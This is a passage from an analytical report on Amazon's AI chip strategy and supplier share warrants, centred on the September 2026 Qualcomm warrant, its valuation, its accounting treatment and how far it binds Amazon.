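Jassy made the financial case for Trainium in his April letter to shareholders, which Amazon (2026) summarized. He wrote that Trainium2 had about 30 percent better price-performance (work per dollar) than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 was 30 to 40 percent better than Trainium2. Together these figures imply that Trainium3 does about 1.7 to 1.8 times as much work per dollar as those GPUs. Jassy did not name the GPUs, and the comparison with Nvidia's newer products may be less favorable. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) says that customers including Anthropic were cutting their costs by "up to 50%", but that is only the best result.

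Jassy also expected Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars in capital spending each year once it was used at scale. For inference, he expected it to add several percentage points to operating margin compared with other companies' chips. This is a strong argument against buying inference chips from Qualcomm. If Trainium is that much cheaper, moving a job to an outside chip could reduce Amazon's profit, unless Trainium is sold out or does that job badly.

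Revenue from Amazon's chip business reached an annual rate of more than $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $25 billion by July. These figures include Graviton and Nitro and come from renting out servers, because Amazon did not yet sell the chips themselves. Jassy estimated in April that the rate would be about $50 billion if the business were a separate company selling that year's chips to AWS and others.

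AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025 but still could not meet demand. By April 2026, Trainium2 was largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly fully booked and customers had reserved much of Trainium4. Amazon had also turned down two large customers that had each asked to buy all the Graviton capacity available in 2026. In July, Jassy said customers had already reserved most of AWS's 2027 capacity and some of its 2028 capacity, according to the transcript published by VectorShift (2026). Some customers also wanted to buy Trainium chips for use outside Amazon's cloud, which he thought Amazon might well allow in the future.

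Another chip supplier can't fix every possible cause of the shortage. If AWS lacks electricity or buildings, Qualcomm's chips can help only by doing more work per watt. Jassy also mentioned the memory shortage, but said Amazon had spotted it early and secured enough supply.

### Splitting inference with Cerebras

In March 2026 Amazon announced a plan with Cerebras, an American AI chip company, to use both companies' chips in Bedrock, Amazon's inference service (Amazon, 2026). Trainium would handle prefill, the reading of the prompt, and Cerebras's CS-3 machine would handle decode, the writing of the answer. Decode speed depends mainly on how fast data moves from memory to the computing units. The CS-3 contains a single chip made from almost an entire wafer, with memory and computing units on the same piece of silicon, so its memory can deliver data much faster than the separate memory stacks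 around a GPU or a Trainium chip.

After Trainium processes a prompt, it has to send its stored results to the Cerebras machine over AWS's Elastic Fabric Adapter, a fast network. The transfer takes time and requires extra equipment, so the arrangement makes sense only if the benefit of faster decoding outweighs both.

AWS and Cerebras, the sellers, expected large gains in speed and capacity. David Brown, an AWS vice president, said inference would be "an order of magnitude faster", and Cerebras claimed that dividing the work would provide five times as much capacity for high-speed inference, because the CS-3 would no longer spend time on prompts. Cerebras also estimated that AI agents writing code produce about 15 times as many tokens per query as an ordinary chat, which makes slow decoding a bigger problem.

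Amazon planned to launch the service within a couple of months. *AWS Rises to the Agentic AI Moment With Cerebras Integration* (Burke, 2026) describes the collaboration as multi-year. The collaboration did not replace Trainium, but it showed that Amazon would use an outside supplier for decode when speed mattered enough, even though it had its own inference chip. A Qualcomm decode chip could fill a similar role, perhaps at lower cost, but it would then compete with both Cerebras and Trainium.

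### Why Amazon would want another supplier

Before September 2026, Amazon had given only general reasons for using several suppliers. In July, speaking about Nvidia, Jassy said that customers want choice, and that it is good for competition and for "driving the cost of inference down". When the Qualcomm deal was announced, AWS vice president Prasad Kalyanaraman said in a statement quoted by Futurum that the collaboration would make Amazon's infrastructure faster, more efficient and more cost-effective. Neither explained what Qualcomm could do that Annapurna and its existing partners could not.

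Analysts often suggest bargaining power as a motive, and Amazon's past purchases support the idea. Futurum infers that AWS prefers more than one approved supplier for every part of its systems. For Trainium3, Amazon changed its design partner and memory suppliers, and it planned to use three switch designs over the chip's lifetime. Patel and colleagues say Amazon pushes its suppliers hard on price and leaves Marvell and Alchip much less profit than Broadcom makes on its custom chips. Qualcomm warned in July that margins on its custom chips would be "significantly lower" than usual, which is consistent with that account, though Amazon may not have been one of the customers it had in mind.

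Amazon has discussed its lack of capacity but has not said that it turned to Qualcomm for that reason. Access to wafers is still a plausible motive. A new supplier increases the number of chips Amazon can get only if it brings its own share of factory output. Alchip's chairman, Johnny Shen, said in May that 3-nanometer capacity was extremely tight and worried him more than the memory shortage, according to TrendForce. Qualcomm may be able to bring some capacity, because it buys large numbers of advanced wafers for its shrinking phone business and said in June that it had secured enough for its fiscal 2027 data-center target.

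The case for packaging is weaker. Marvell's trouble with the Trainium2 interposer showed that a supplier's packaging skills can delay a whole product, but Alchip solved that problem. Qualcomm also has much less of a track record with large AI chips than either company.

Amazon may also be short of engineers, although it has not said so. Annapurna has to develop new generations of Graviton, Nitro and Trainium at the same time, including two versions of Trainium4. If Amazon also wanted a specialized inference chip, it could hire more designers and wait for them to build one, or pay Qualcomm to adapt technology that Qualcomm was already developing. Qualcomm also owns SerDes designs through Alphawave, while Annapurna licensed the SerDes designs for Trainium3 from Synopsys.

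## Warrants given to large customers before this deal

By 2026 Amazon had been receiving warrants from its suppliers for about a decade. In 2016 two cargo airlines, Air Transport Services Group and Atlas Air, gave it rights to buy their shares as part of agreements to fly its parcels. Plug Power, a maker of hydrogen fuel cells, gave it warrants in 2017, as did several suppliers of data-center parts from 2021. These warrants are the best evidence of how much Amazon buys from a supplier after receiving a warrant, although suppliers often leave the purchase ceiling out of their filings and almost never disclose Amazon's actual payments.

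### Plug Power, 2017 and 2022

Amazon wanted Plug's fuel cells for its warehouse forklifts. In April 2017 it received a warrant for 55.3 million shares, up to 23 percent of the company, and had to spend at least $600 million for all of it to vest, according to Fortune's *Amazon Is Betting Big on Hydrogen Fuel Cell Technology* (2017). The stock market had valued Plug at $319 million the day before. Plug's shares jumped 68.5 percent on the news, to $2.19, before the market opened. Amazon's exercise price for most of the warrant was $1.19, slightly below the previous close of about $1.30, so the jump left Amazon with a paper gain of about $1 on each of those shares.

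The warrant ran for ten years and had three parts. The first 5.8 million shares vested on signing, and another 29.1 million vested as Amazon's payments rose to $200 million. The last 20.4 million were to vest in steps over the next $400 million of payments. Plug would set the exercise price of the last part only after the second part had vested, according to its restated 2020 accounts on CapEdge. Amazon reached that point in November 2020, after three years and seven months. Plug's shares had risen so much by then that the exercise price for the last part was $13.81.

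Plug waived the remaining conditions on 31 December 2020, and the entire last part vested at once, according to the customer warrant note in Plug Power's 2025 accounts. None of that part had vested earlier, so Amazon must have paid less than $250 million, the level at which the first step would have vested. Amazon received the whole warrant for between a third and about two-fifths of the purchases originally required. Accounting rules treat a customer's warrant as a discount, so Plug had to deduct the value of the newly vested shares from its sales, and its reported revenue for 2020 was negative.

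Amazon had exercised none of the warrant by the end of 2019, according to Plug Power's *10-K* for that year. It later bought 34,917,912 shares, exactly the number in the warrant's two cheaper parts. At the end of 2025, when Plug traded at around $2, Amazon had bought none of the 20.4 million shares available to it at $13.81 each.

Plug gave Amazon a second warrant in August 2022, for 16 million shares, alongside a seven-year agreement to supply hydrogen until August 2029, with a ceiling of $2.1 billion. The exercise price for the first 9 million shares was $22.98, the average market price over the previous 30 trading days (H2Tech, *Plug Power and Amazon sign green H2 agreement*, 2022). The price of the other 7 million would again be set later, at 90 percent of the market average once the first 9 million had vested.

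By the end of 2025, only 3.5 million shares of Amazon's Plug warrant, or 22 percent, had vested. One million of these vested on signing and another million in the second quarter of 2023. The current part of the warrant covers 7 million shares and $1 billion of payments, and 1.5 million of those shares had vested. If shares vest in proportion to payments, Amazon had paid a little over $200 million of the $1 billion. Only half a million shares vested in 2025, the year Plug was due to start delivering the hydrogen. Amazon had not exercised the warrant for any of the vested shares, which is unsurprising because the exercise price was more than ten times the market price.

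Walmart's experience with Plug was similar. In July 2017 it received a warrant of the same size as Amazon's, which it exercised for 13.1 million shares. In December 2025 it gave up its vested right to buy another 34.6 million, under an agreement that gives it a license to use some of Plug's technology if certain events occur. Walmart presumably thought the right was worth little.

### Credo, Astera Labs and Fabrinet

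The first of the data-center suppliers was Credo, an American company that makes cables with signal-boosting circuits at each end. In December 2021, a month before its stock-market listing, it gave Amazon a seven-year warrant to buy 4.08 million shares, about 2.9 percent of the company, at $10.74 each. Credo's *Exhibit 10.17* (2021), the warrant, describes that price as meant to reflect the shares' fair market value. Credo sold shares to the public at $10 when it listed.

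The warrant also influenced what Amazon would buy. Only 40,000 shares vested immediately. The next batch required spending a set amount on cables, and later batches counted payments for any Credo product. Payments by companies buying on Amazon's behalf also counted, which matters because contract manufacturers assemble many of hyperscalers' servers. Credo blacked out the size of each step in the public copy.

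Its annual accounts give the ceiling as $201 million. According to the version published as edgar.tools' *Revenue Recognition*, 1.1 million shares had vested by 27 April 2024 and all 4.1 million by 3 May 2025. Amazon therefore spent the full $201 million in about 40 months, less than half the time it had. Most of the spending probably came in the final year, when almost three-quarters of the shares vested.

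Credo had valued the warrant at $4.65 a share when it was issued, or about $19 million in total, which amounts to a discount of about 9 percent on purchases of $201 million. Amazon's benefit can be much larger. Exercising the whole warrant at a Credo share price of $50 would gain Amazon $160 million, about four-fifths of what it had to spend to earn the warrant. Credo traded well above $50 in the second half of 2025. Credo's accounts do not show whether Amazon has exercised any of the warrant.

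Astera Labs, whose chips keep data signals clean between processors, gave Amazon a warrant over 1.48 million shares in October 2022 and a second over 0.83 million a year later. Both have an exercise price of $20.34 a share and expire in October 2029. Astera, then still private, valued its ordinary shares at $10.64 when it issued the first warrant and $17.62 when it issued the second, so Amazon would gain only if the shares rose above $20.34.

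The 2025 annual report of Astera Labs mentions "specified tranches" of payments but no ceiling, and Astera withheld some terms from the public copy of the first warrant, Astera Labs' *Exhibit 10.12* (2022). About 20 percent of the 2.32 million shares had vested by the end of 2024, and 50 percent by the end of 2025, but Amazon had not exercised any. The annual report's figures for employee stock options imply a share price of about $166 at the end of 2025. At that price, Amazon's vested shares would be worth about $170 million more than their exercise price. Astera had deducted only $7.7 million from its revenue for them over three years, because the accounting uses the warrant's estimated value on the day of issue and ignores later rises in the share price.

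Astera also has to report how many unvested shares will probably vest. At the end of 2024 it reported 50,439, but nearly 700,000 vested in 2025. A low estimate is evidently a poor guide to how much a customer will buy.

In February 2026 Astera issued a third warrant, for 3.26 million shares at $142.82 each, seven times the earlier price. The warrant vests in full if Amazon buys $6.5 billion of Astera's switches, signal chips and optical products, according to Astera Labs' *Form 8-K* (2026). To reach that total over the warrant's seven-year term, Amazon would have to spend an average of about $930 million a year, more than Astera's 2025 revenue of about $850 million. Astera expected the warrant to lower its gross margin by about two percentage points from the second quarter of 2026, according to iTiger's *Why Amazon's $6.5 billion chip deal with Astera Labs*.

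The fourth supplier, Fabrinet, makes optical modules and other precision equipment to other companies' designs. It had revenue of $4.6 billion in the year to June 2026, according to I-Connect007, and its warrant is small by comparison, covering 381,922 shares at $208.48 each. Fabrinet issued the warrant in March 2025 for seven years, and a tenth of the shares vested on signing. By 26 June 2026, 85,942 shares, or 23 percent, had vested and Amazon had exercised none, according to Fabrinet's annual report. The report does not give a purchase ceiling, so it is unclear how much Amazon had spent. Fabrinet's shares were worth about $525 by then, judging by the value the company put on its employees' unvested shares, which gave Amazon a paper gain of about $27 million on the vested part.

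Marvell also gave Amazon a warrant in December 2024, as part of the five-year agreement that failed to secure it the work on Trainium3.

### What made Amazon buy more or less

At the last count, three of these warrants had run for 38 to 40 of their 84 months. By then, all of Credo's had vested, compared with half of Astera's first two and 22 percent of Plug's second. The terms were broadly alike, so they don't explain the difference. Amazon was building AI data centers as fast as it could, and these need large numbers of cables and signal chips, but it needed hydrogen less urgently.

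The share price may also have made some difference. Amazon's warrants for Credo and Astera shares became more valuable as it bought from those companies, so it gained from vesting more of them. Plug's shares were far below $22.98, so vesting another batch was worth very little. Futurum argues that a warrant of this kind makes it more expensive for Amazon to switch suppliers. That holds when the supplier's shares have risen, but the effect fades if they fall well below the exercise price, which is also when the supplier is most likely to need the orders.

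A large order from Amazon also tends to raise a small company's share price, as it did Plug's in 2017, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Credo and Astera might have sold Amazon just as much without issuing warrants, in which case the warrants were simply a discount.

A vesting figure can also overstate what Amazon has bought, as it did when Plug waived its conditions. Several of the warrants vest early if control of the supplier changes. Plug's second warrant becomes 60 percent vested if it has not already reached that level, while Fabrinet's warrant and Astera's 2026 warrant vest in full, with some exceptions for Astera's. Fabrinet's also vests in full if Amazon ends the commercial agreement for cause, meaning a serious failure by Fabrinet.

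### One cent or the market price

In October 2025 the chip company AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. The shares vest in steps as OpenAI installs AMD processors drawing up to six gigawatts of power, with the first gigawatt planned for the second half of 2026. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets, the last of which is $600. In February 2026 AMD gave Meta a very similar warrant, also for up to 160 million shares at one cent each and tied to six gigawatts of processors.

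If a supplier's shares trade at $150, a customer's vested right to buy one for a cent is worth $149.99. The right is worth $99.99 if the price falls to $100 and $199.99 if it rises to $200, so the customer has in effect received a free share. If the exercise price is $150 instead, the customer gains nothing by exercising at a share price of $100 or $150, and gains $50 at $200. The supplier's existing shareholders then give up only the value above $150 a share.

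AMD's shares traded at about $165 just before the OpenAI announcement. If the whole warrant vests and AMD reaches $600, OpenAI's shares will be worth about $96 billion. If the exercise price were $165, OpenAI's gain would be about $70 billion. The $26 billion difference is what the 160 million shares were already worth before the deal. The price targets give AMD's shareholders some protection, because the last shares vest only after a very large rise. But once a target is met, OpenAI receives the full value of the shares, not just the increase.

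A warrant has value on the day it is issued even if its exercise price equals the market price. Companies usually estimate this value with the Black-Scholes formula, which uses the share price, the exercise price, the time left, interest rates and how much the share price tends to move. Fabrinet valued its warrant, with an exercise price of $208.48, at $102.88 a share. Credo valued its warrant, with an exercise price of $10.74, at $4.65 a share. A seven-year right to buy at the market price was therefore worth between 40 and 50 percent as much as a free share, before allowing for the chance that the customer would buy too little for the warrant to vest.

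All of Amazon's warrants in the table below are closer to the second kind. Amazon does not need cheap shares to finance its purchases, but OpenAI was losing money and could sell vested AMD shares to help pay for more processors. AMD was also trying to establish its chips as an alternative to Nvidia's and may have had to offer more.

### The largest deals compared

Marvell's agreement with Google has the largest purchase ceiling. The warrant vests as Google makes up to $120 billion of purchases, according to Futurum, which is twice the ceiling in Qualcomm's agreement with Amazon. Futurum does not report the number of shares or the exercise price, so the $120 billion figure alone is not enough to estimate Google's potential gain.

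| Customer and supplier | Shares | Exercise price | Needed for full vesting | Vested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Plug Power, April 2017 | 55.3 million | $1.19 for 34.9 million, $13.81 for the rest | $600 million | 100% by December 2020, after $200–250 million of payments |
| Amazon and Credo, December 2021 | 4.08 million | $10.74 | $201 million | 100% by May 2025 |
| Amazon and Plug Power, August 2022 | 16 million | $22.98 for 9 million, the rest not yet set | $2.1 billion | 22% by December 2025 |
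| Amazon and Astera Labs, October 2022 and 2023 | 2.32 million | $20.34 | Payments not specified in the annual report | 50% by December 2025 |
| Amazon and Fabrinet, March 2025 | 0.38 million | $208.48 | Payments not specified in the annual report | 23% by June 2026 |
| OpenAI and AMD, October 2025 | 160 million | $0.01 | Six gigawatts and share-price targets | First shares tied to the first gigawatt |
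| Amazon and Astera Labs, February 2026 | 3.26 million | $142.82 | $6.5 billion | No shares reported as vesting on signing |
| Meta and AMD, February 2026 | 160 million | $0.01 | Six gigawatts and share-price targets | First shares tied to the first gigawatt |
| Google and Marvell | Not reported | Not reported | $120 billion | Not reported |
| Amazon and Qualcomm, September 2026 | 25 million | $161.26 | $60 billion | 15% on signing |

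All these deals tie shares to purchases, and Futurum describes the structure as a standard template. It treats the AMD agreement as the precedent for Qualcomm's, but Amazon was tying shares to purchases eight years before OpenAI did, and Qualcomm's exercise price makes its deal much more like Credo's or Astera's than AMD's. Manufacturing Dive calls the Qualcomm deal the latest case of chipmakers "selling stakes in their companies to fuel growth", but a warrant, unlike a sale of shares, may bring in cash only years later or never.

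Amazon's warrants have become less generous relative to what it has to buy. Credo's warrant covered 22 cents' worth of shares, at the exercise price, for every dollar Amazon had to spend for it to vest fully. Astera's third warrant covers about 7 cents' worth, and Qualcomm's slightly less. A small company with few customers has more reason to give up shares for a large order than an established one does. But 15 percent of Qualcomm's warrant vested on signing, a larger portion than in any of the other Amazon deals in the table.

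Credo's $201 million is the only ceiling in the table that Amazon is known to have reached through its purchases. Qualcomm's ceiling, $60 billion, is about 300 times as high. Amazon spent the $201 million on cables that it could install alongside almost any AI chip, including its own Trainium. To reach Qualcomm's ceiling, it would probably also have to buy several generations of custom inference chips that compete with Trainium.

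## The warrant of September 2026 and what it is worth

TMTPost names Amazon Data Services and some of its affiliates as Qualcomm's partners in the supply agreement. The warrant went to a different Amazon subsidiary, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings, according to Inversor Latam's *Qualcomm emitió un warrant a Amazon* (2026). Purchases by Amazon's data-center business therefore earn share rights for Amazon's investment company.

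### The terms

Amazon's right to buy 3.75 million shares vested on signing, and exercising it in cash would cost about $605 million. *高通向亞馬遜發認股權證 獲採購多達600億美元晶片*, an article in the Hong Kong business newspaper 信報, wrongly says that Amazon has already exercised this right.

The other 21.25 million shares can vest when Amazon signs certain commercial agreements, places binding purchase orders, or buys products. Some may therefore vest before Amazon has paid Qualcomm anything for the products concerned, and the vested total could greatly overstate Amazon's payments. Futurum nonetheless suggests watching the pace of vesting as a sign of how much Amazon is buying.

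TMTPost, Futurum, Reuters and Sidley all describe the filing, but none of them says how many shares vest at each step or how much Amazon has to sign, order or pay to reach it. They also don't say whether more shares would vest if another company bought Qualcomm, as happens under several of Amazon's earlier warrants. Credo blacked out the numbers for each step in the public copy of its warrant, so Qualcomm's may stay secret too.

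It is also not entirely clear which purchases count. The terms cover server chips, technology, systems and manufacturing services from Qualcomm Technologies. The chips Amazon buys for its Alexa devices don't seem to fit any of these categories. Optical parts might count as technology or systems, but the published descriptions don't list them separately.

### The $60 billion ceiling

Amazon has not committed to spending the full $60 billion, as Channel Insider's *Amazon Could Acquire $4B Qualcomm Stake Under AWS AI Deal* also points out. The companies could have agreed to vest any number of shares at signing, so the 15 percent of the warrant that vested does not imply an initial commitment of $9 billion, which is 15 percent of $60 billion.

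Amazon has until September 2036 to reach the ceiling. If it spends $1 billion in fiscal 2027, its purchases would have to grow by about 37 percent a year to total $60 billion over ten years, and it would spend about $17 billion in the last year.

The $60 billion figure isn't much help in judging Qualcomm's target of $15 billion in data-center revenue in fiscal 2029, though Futurum thinks the agreement provides "measurable milestones" for doing so. If Amazon's spending grew 37 percent a year, it could reach $60 billion on time with only about $1.9 billion spent in fiscal 2029, an eighth of the target. If Amazon spent $6 billion every year, it would provide 40 percent of the target. Qualcomm could also meet the target with other customers while Amazon bought very little.

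### What Amazon gains at different share prices

Amazon's gain from exercising the warrant depends on the number of vested shares, N, and Qualcomm's share price on the day, P:

Gain = N × (P − $161.26)

The warrant was slightly profitable from the start. Share prices that 信報 reported on the day of the announcement imply that Qualcomm closed at about $168.70 on the previous trading day, Friday 4 September. At that price Amazon would gain $7.44 a share, or $28 million on the 3.75 million vested shares. Qualcomm has not publicly explained how it set the exercise price of $161.26. It may have averaged the market price over several weeks, as Plug Power did for its 2022 warrant. Reuters (2026) reported that Qualcomm's shares had rebounded in August, so such an average would probably have been below the latest price.

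In a cashless exercise, Amazon would pay nothing and receive fewer shares. The usual formula is:

Shares received = N × (P − $161.26) ÷ P

At a share price of $200, the full warrant would give Amazon 25 million × $38.74 ÷ $200, or about 4.84 million shares. These would be worth $969 million, the same as Amazon's gain from a cash exercise at that price. The table assumes the whole warrant has vested and compares the new shares with the 1,070 million Qualcomm had in early November.

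| Qualcomm's share price | Amazon's gain | Gain as a percentage of $60 billion | Shares received without paying cash | Increase in Qualcomm's share count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $161.26 or less | None | 0% | None | 0% |
| $180 | $0.47 billion | 0.8% | 2.6 million | 0.2% |
| $200 | $0.97 billion | 1.6% | 4.8 million | 0.5% |
| $250 | $2.22 billion | 3.7% | 8.9 million | 0.8% |
| $322.52 (double the exercise price) | $4.03 billion | 6.7% | 12.5 million | 1.2% |
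| $500 | $8.47 billion | 14.1% | 16.9 million | 1.6% |

A cash exercise would increase Qualcomm's share count by all 25 million shares, or 2.3 percent, but its other shareholders would lose less than that percentage implies because Qualcomm would also receive $4.03 billion. At $200 a share, it could use the money to buy back 20.16 million shares, leaving a net increase of 4.84 million, the same as in a cashless exercise.

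The percentages in the table apply if Amazon spends the full $60 billion. Its gain would be larger relative to its spending if it stopped early, because 15 percent of the warrant has already vested. If the remaining shares vest in proportion to payments and Qualcomm trades at $200, Amazon would have the right to 7.3 million shares after spending $10 billion, for a gain of $282 million, or 2.8 percent of its spending. If it stopped after $1 billion, its gain would be about $159 million, or 16 percent.

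### The value on the day of issue

All these gains depend on future share prices. To value the warrant on the day of issue, Qualcomm's accountants can use the Black-Scholes formula:

Value per share = S × e^(−qT) × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

S is the share price, K the exercise price, T the number of years left, r the interest rate and q the dividend as a percentage of the share price. Amazon receives no dividends on shares it hasn't yet bought, so the formula deducts them. N() is the normal distribution function, which converts d₁ and d₂ into numbers between 0 and 1. They depend on all the other inputs and on volatility (σ), a measure of how much the share price moves in a year:

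d₁ = [ln(S ÷ K) + (r − q + σ² ÷ 2) × T] ÷ (σ√T), and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

The first half of the formula is today's value of the shares Amazon may receive, counting only the outcomes in which it exercises the warrant. The second half is today's value of what Amazon would pay for them in those outcomes.

Reasonable inputs are a share price of $168.70, a term of ten years, an interest rate of 4 percent, a dividend yield of 2 percent and volatility of 40 percent, though Qualcomm's own may differ. N(d₁) is then about 0.80 and N(d₂) about 0.33, and the right to buy one share is worth about $74. The whole warrant is worth about $1.85 billion, or 3.1 percent of $60 billion, and the part that vested on signing is worth about $280 million. Volatility is the hardest input to estimate. At 30 percent the warrant would be worth about $1.5 billion, and at 50 percent about $2.1 billion.

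The estimate of $74 is 44 percent of the share price, within the 40 to 50 percent that Credo and Fabrinet estimated for their warrants. A Reuters story in the Malaysian newspaper The Star put the warrant's value at about $4 billion, which would be correct only if the right to buy a share were worth almost as much as the share itself.

All these values assume that the whole warrant vests. They should be lower to account for the chance, which could be large, that Amazon won't buy enough for that to happen. If Amazon ended up with half the shares, for example, Qualcomm would have given away rights worth about $0.9 billion on the day of issue.

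Google got better terms from Marvell a few weeks earlier. Google's warrant lets it buy a stake worth up to $12.2 billion, according to the same Reuters story. That is about 10 cents of stock for each dollar of its $120 billion ceiling, compared with just under 7 cents for Amazon.

### The effect on Qualcomm's reported revenue

Under ASC 606, the US accounting standard for revenue, a company that gives a customer something of value must normally deduct that value from the revenue it earns from the customer. The exception is a payment for a separate product or service that the customer supplies. Amazon supplies nothing in return for the warrant except its orders, so the warrant reduces Qualcomm's revenue, just as a price cut would. Another standard, ASC 718, requires Qualcomm to measure the warrant at its value on the day of issue.

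If that value is $1.85 billion and Qualcomm spreads it evenly over $60 billion of sales, Qualcomm will report about $969 million in revenue for every $1 billion that Amazon pays. The deduction does not reduce the cost of making the chips, so it comes entirely out of gross profit. A gross margin of 35 percent would fall to about 33 percent. Qualcomm may already have allowed for this in its July forecast for the profit on its custom chips, since the companies were probably negotiating by then.

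The deduction per share stays the same regardless of the share price. At $500 a share, Amazon would gain $339 on each share, but Qualcomm would still deduct about $74. If the price fell to $50 and stayed there until 2036, the warrant would expire worthless, and Qualcomm would already have deducted about $74 for every vested share. The reported cost is a reasonable estimate of what Qualcomm gave away in September 2026, but it may differ greatly from what Amazon eventually receives.

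The timing of the deduction from revenue differs between the shares that vested on signing and the rest. The first group is like an advance payment to a customer, which a company can often record as an asset and deduct gradually as the customer buys. For the other shares, Qualcomm has to judge which steps Amazon will probably reach. It can then start deducting the cost of a step before the shares vest, as Amazon makes the purchases that count toward it. If Qualcomm changes its mind about a step, it has to correct the revenue it has already reported.

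The US accounting standards board tightened this part of the rules in May 2025 with an update, ASU 2025-04. Some companies had treated purchase targets in a way that let them delay the deduction. The update makes clear that a target based on a customer's purchases is a performance condition, so the company must estimate the likely outcome. Qualcomm must apply the update from fiscal 2028, which begins in September 2027, and may do so earlier.

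The warrant may already have reduced Qualcomm's reported revenue for the September 2026 quarter. EconoTimes reports that revenue was $10.322 billion under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the official US rules, and $10.442 billion in Qualcomm's adjusted figures, which leave out items that management considers unrepresentative. EconoTimes does not explain the $120 million difference. However, Qualcomm had issued the warrant 24 days before the quarter ended, and a company might leave out a deduction for a customer's warrant when it adjusts its revenue.

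The amounts don't match well, though, because the estimate above values the vested part of the warrant at about $280 million. For 3.75 million shares to account for exactly $120 million, the right to buy each one would have to be worth $32, which is far too low for a ten-year right unless Qualcomm's share price hardly moves. Qualcomm may have deducted only part of the value in September, but it didn't expect revenue from Amazon until the December quarter, so there should have been few sales to deduct it from. The difference could easily have another cause.

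If Qualcomm leaves the warrant out of its adjusted revenue, investors should judge the Amazon business by the GAAP figure, because the adjusted figure would count the chips at their price before the discount.

### Circular financing

Reuters wrote that the agreement "highlights intertwined financing in the AI boom", and Futurum called it a "circular commerce structure". Both descriptions relate to a common worry that suppliers to AI companies are giving their customers the money to buy their products. The sales then look like independent demand when the supplier is paying for them. The practice can also cause heavy losses. Around 2000, telecommunications equipment makers such as Lucent lent large sums to the phone companies that bought from them. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the suppliers lost both the loans and the orders.

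The warrant gives Amazon no money to spend on chips. Amazon pays Qualcomm for its products in cash, and if it exercises the warrant in cash, it also pays Qualcomm for the shares. It can turn the shares into cash only by selling them to other investors. If Qualcomm's share price collapsed, Amazon would lose its paper gain but would still have to pay for everything it had ordered.

The accounting rules suggest that the warrant works more like a volume discount. Suppliers in most industries offer rebates to customers that buy a lot, and these aren't usually considered circular. Qualcomm's shareholders bear the cost of this rebate, because it dilutes their stake in the company. The size of the discount is also some evidence that Amazon wants the chips. Even at a share price of $500, Amazon's gain would cover only 14 percent of $60 billion of purchases, and Amazon would have to pay the rest itself.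 A customer with no use for the chips would lose a lot of money if it bought them just to get the shares.

Some money does flow the other way. Qualcomm plans to do more of its chip-design work on AWS (Qualcomm, 2026). It will use Bedrock for electronic design automation, the software that lays out and simulates chips, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026). The simulations need a lot of computing power, especially in the months before tape-out, so renting extra computers for the busiest periods can make sense. AI models can write tests, find errors and adjust layouts. Qualcomm hopes this will shorten its design cycles. Futurum says AI is already shortening schedules for users of the main design programs, from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

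Qualcomm has not said how much it will spend. Spending $200 million a year, for example, would equal about 3 percent of Amazon's annual payments to Qualcomm if Amazon spread the $60 billion evenly. It would equal 20 percent in a year when Amazon bought only $1 billion of chips.

A chip designer has good reasons to rent computers whether or not the owner is also a customer, so this spending isn't a sham. But the companies announced both halves of the deal together, and outsiders can't tell whether Qualcomm would have chosen AWS on price alone. Accounting rules provide some protection, because Qualcomm would have to deduct anything it paid AWS above a fair price for computing from its Amazon revenue. However, the fair price of a large, negotiated cloud contract is hard to establish, and auditors have to rely partly on Qualcomm's own estimate.

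"Circular" is therefore a fair description of the cloud spending but a poor one of the warrant. Most of the money also goes from Amazon to Qualcomm, unless Amazon's orders turn out to be very small.

### How far the warrant binds Amazon

The warrant makes it more expensive for Amazon to buy from Qualcomm's competitors, as Futurum argues, but probably not by much. If the 21.25 million unvested shares vest evenly over $60 billion of payments, each $1 billion earns Amazon the right to buy about 354,000 shares. At $74 each, these rights are worth about $26 million, or 2.6 percent of the purchase. A competitor could offset this advantage by offering the same chip for 3 percent less.

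That is enough to decide between two similar offers, but the differences between AI chips are often much larger. Jassy said, for example, that Trainium2 did about 30 percent more work per dollar than comparable GPUs. If Qualcomm's chip were 30 percent worse than Trainium for a particular job, the warrant would make almost no difference to Amazon's choice.

Amazon's incentive to keep buying from Qualcomm rises and falls with Qualcomm's share price. At $500 a share, exercising the rights earned from another $1 billion of purchases would gain Amazon about $120 million, or 12 percent, which is a serious reason to stay with a supplier. A fall in the price weakens the incentive more slowly than one might expect while the warrant has many years left. With the shares at $120 and eight years to go, the right to buy one at $161.26 would still be worth about $40, because the price could recover.

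The unpublished vesting steps could matter more than the average. Suppose two million shares vest when Amazon's payments reach $5 billion, and Amazon has paid $4.8 billion. At a share price of $200, Amazon would gain $77 million from the last $200 million of purchases, or 39 percent of what it spent. It would then have a strong reason to place that order early and much less reason to place the next one. If the steps are large, Qualcomm's sales to Amazon could be uneven for reasons unrelated to demand for the chips.

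Amazon can also stop buying and keep its vested rights until 2036. The published terms don't require it to buy any fixed proportion of its inference chips from Qualcomm. Its firm obligations are the initial commitment and any binding orders it places later.

Engineering work will probably do more than the warrant to keep Amazon with Qualcomm. Once AWS has designed servers around a Qualcomm chip and written software for it, switching suppliers would mean repeating much of that work and waiting for another chip. But this applies mainly within a chip generation. The next chip will need a lot of new engineering whichever company designs it, and when Amazon makes that choice, the warrant adds only a few percent to the value of Qualcomm's offer.

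## The inference chips Qualcomm will supply

Qualcomm and Amazon have published very little about the chips beyond the phrase "customized silicon". They have not described the design or said which Amazon services will use the chips.

Most of the other evidence comes from Qualcomm's finance chief, Akash Palkhiwala, who said on 8 September that Qualcomm was already in production with Amazon and would start earning revenue from the work in the December quarter. Fierce Network paraphrased him as also saying that Qualcomm would provide "multi-generational, multi-product manufacturing for Amazon". Amazon is therefore buying more than one product, though one of them could be an optical part.

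### Whose design is it?

Amazon may have designed the chip itself and hired Qualcomm to turn the design into finished parts, much as it uses Alchip for Trainium3. Alternatively, Qualcomm may be adapting its own architecture, perhaps including HBC, to Amazon's requirements.

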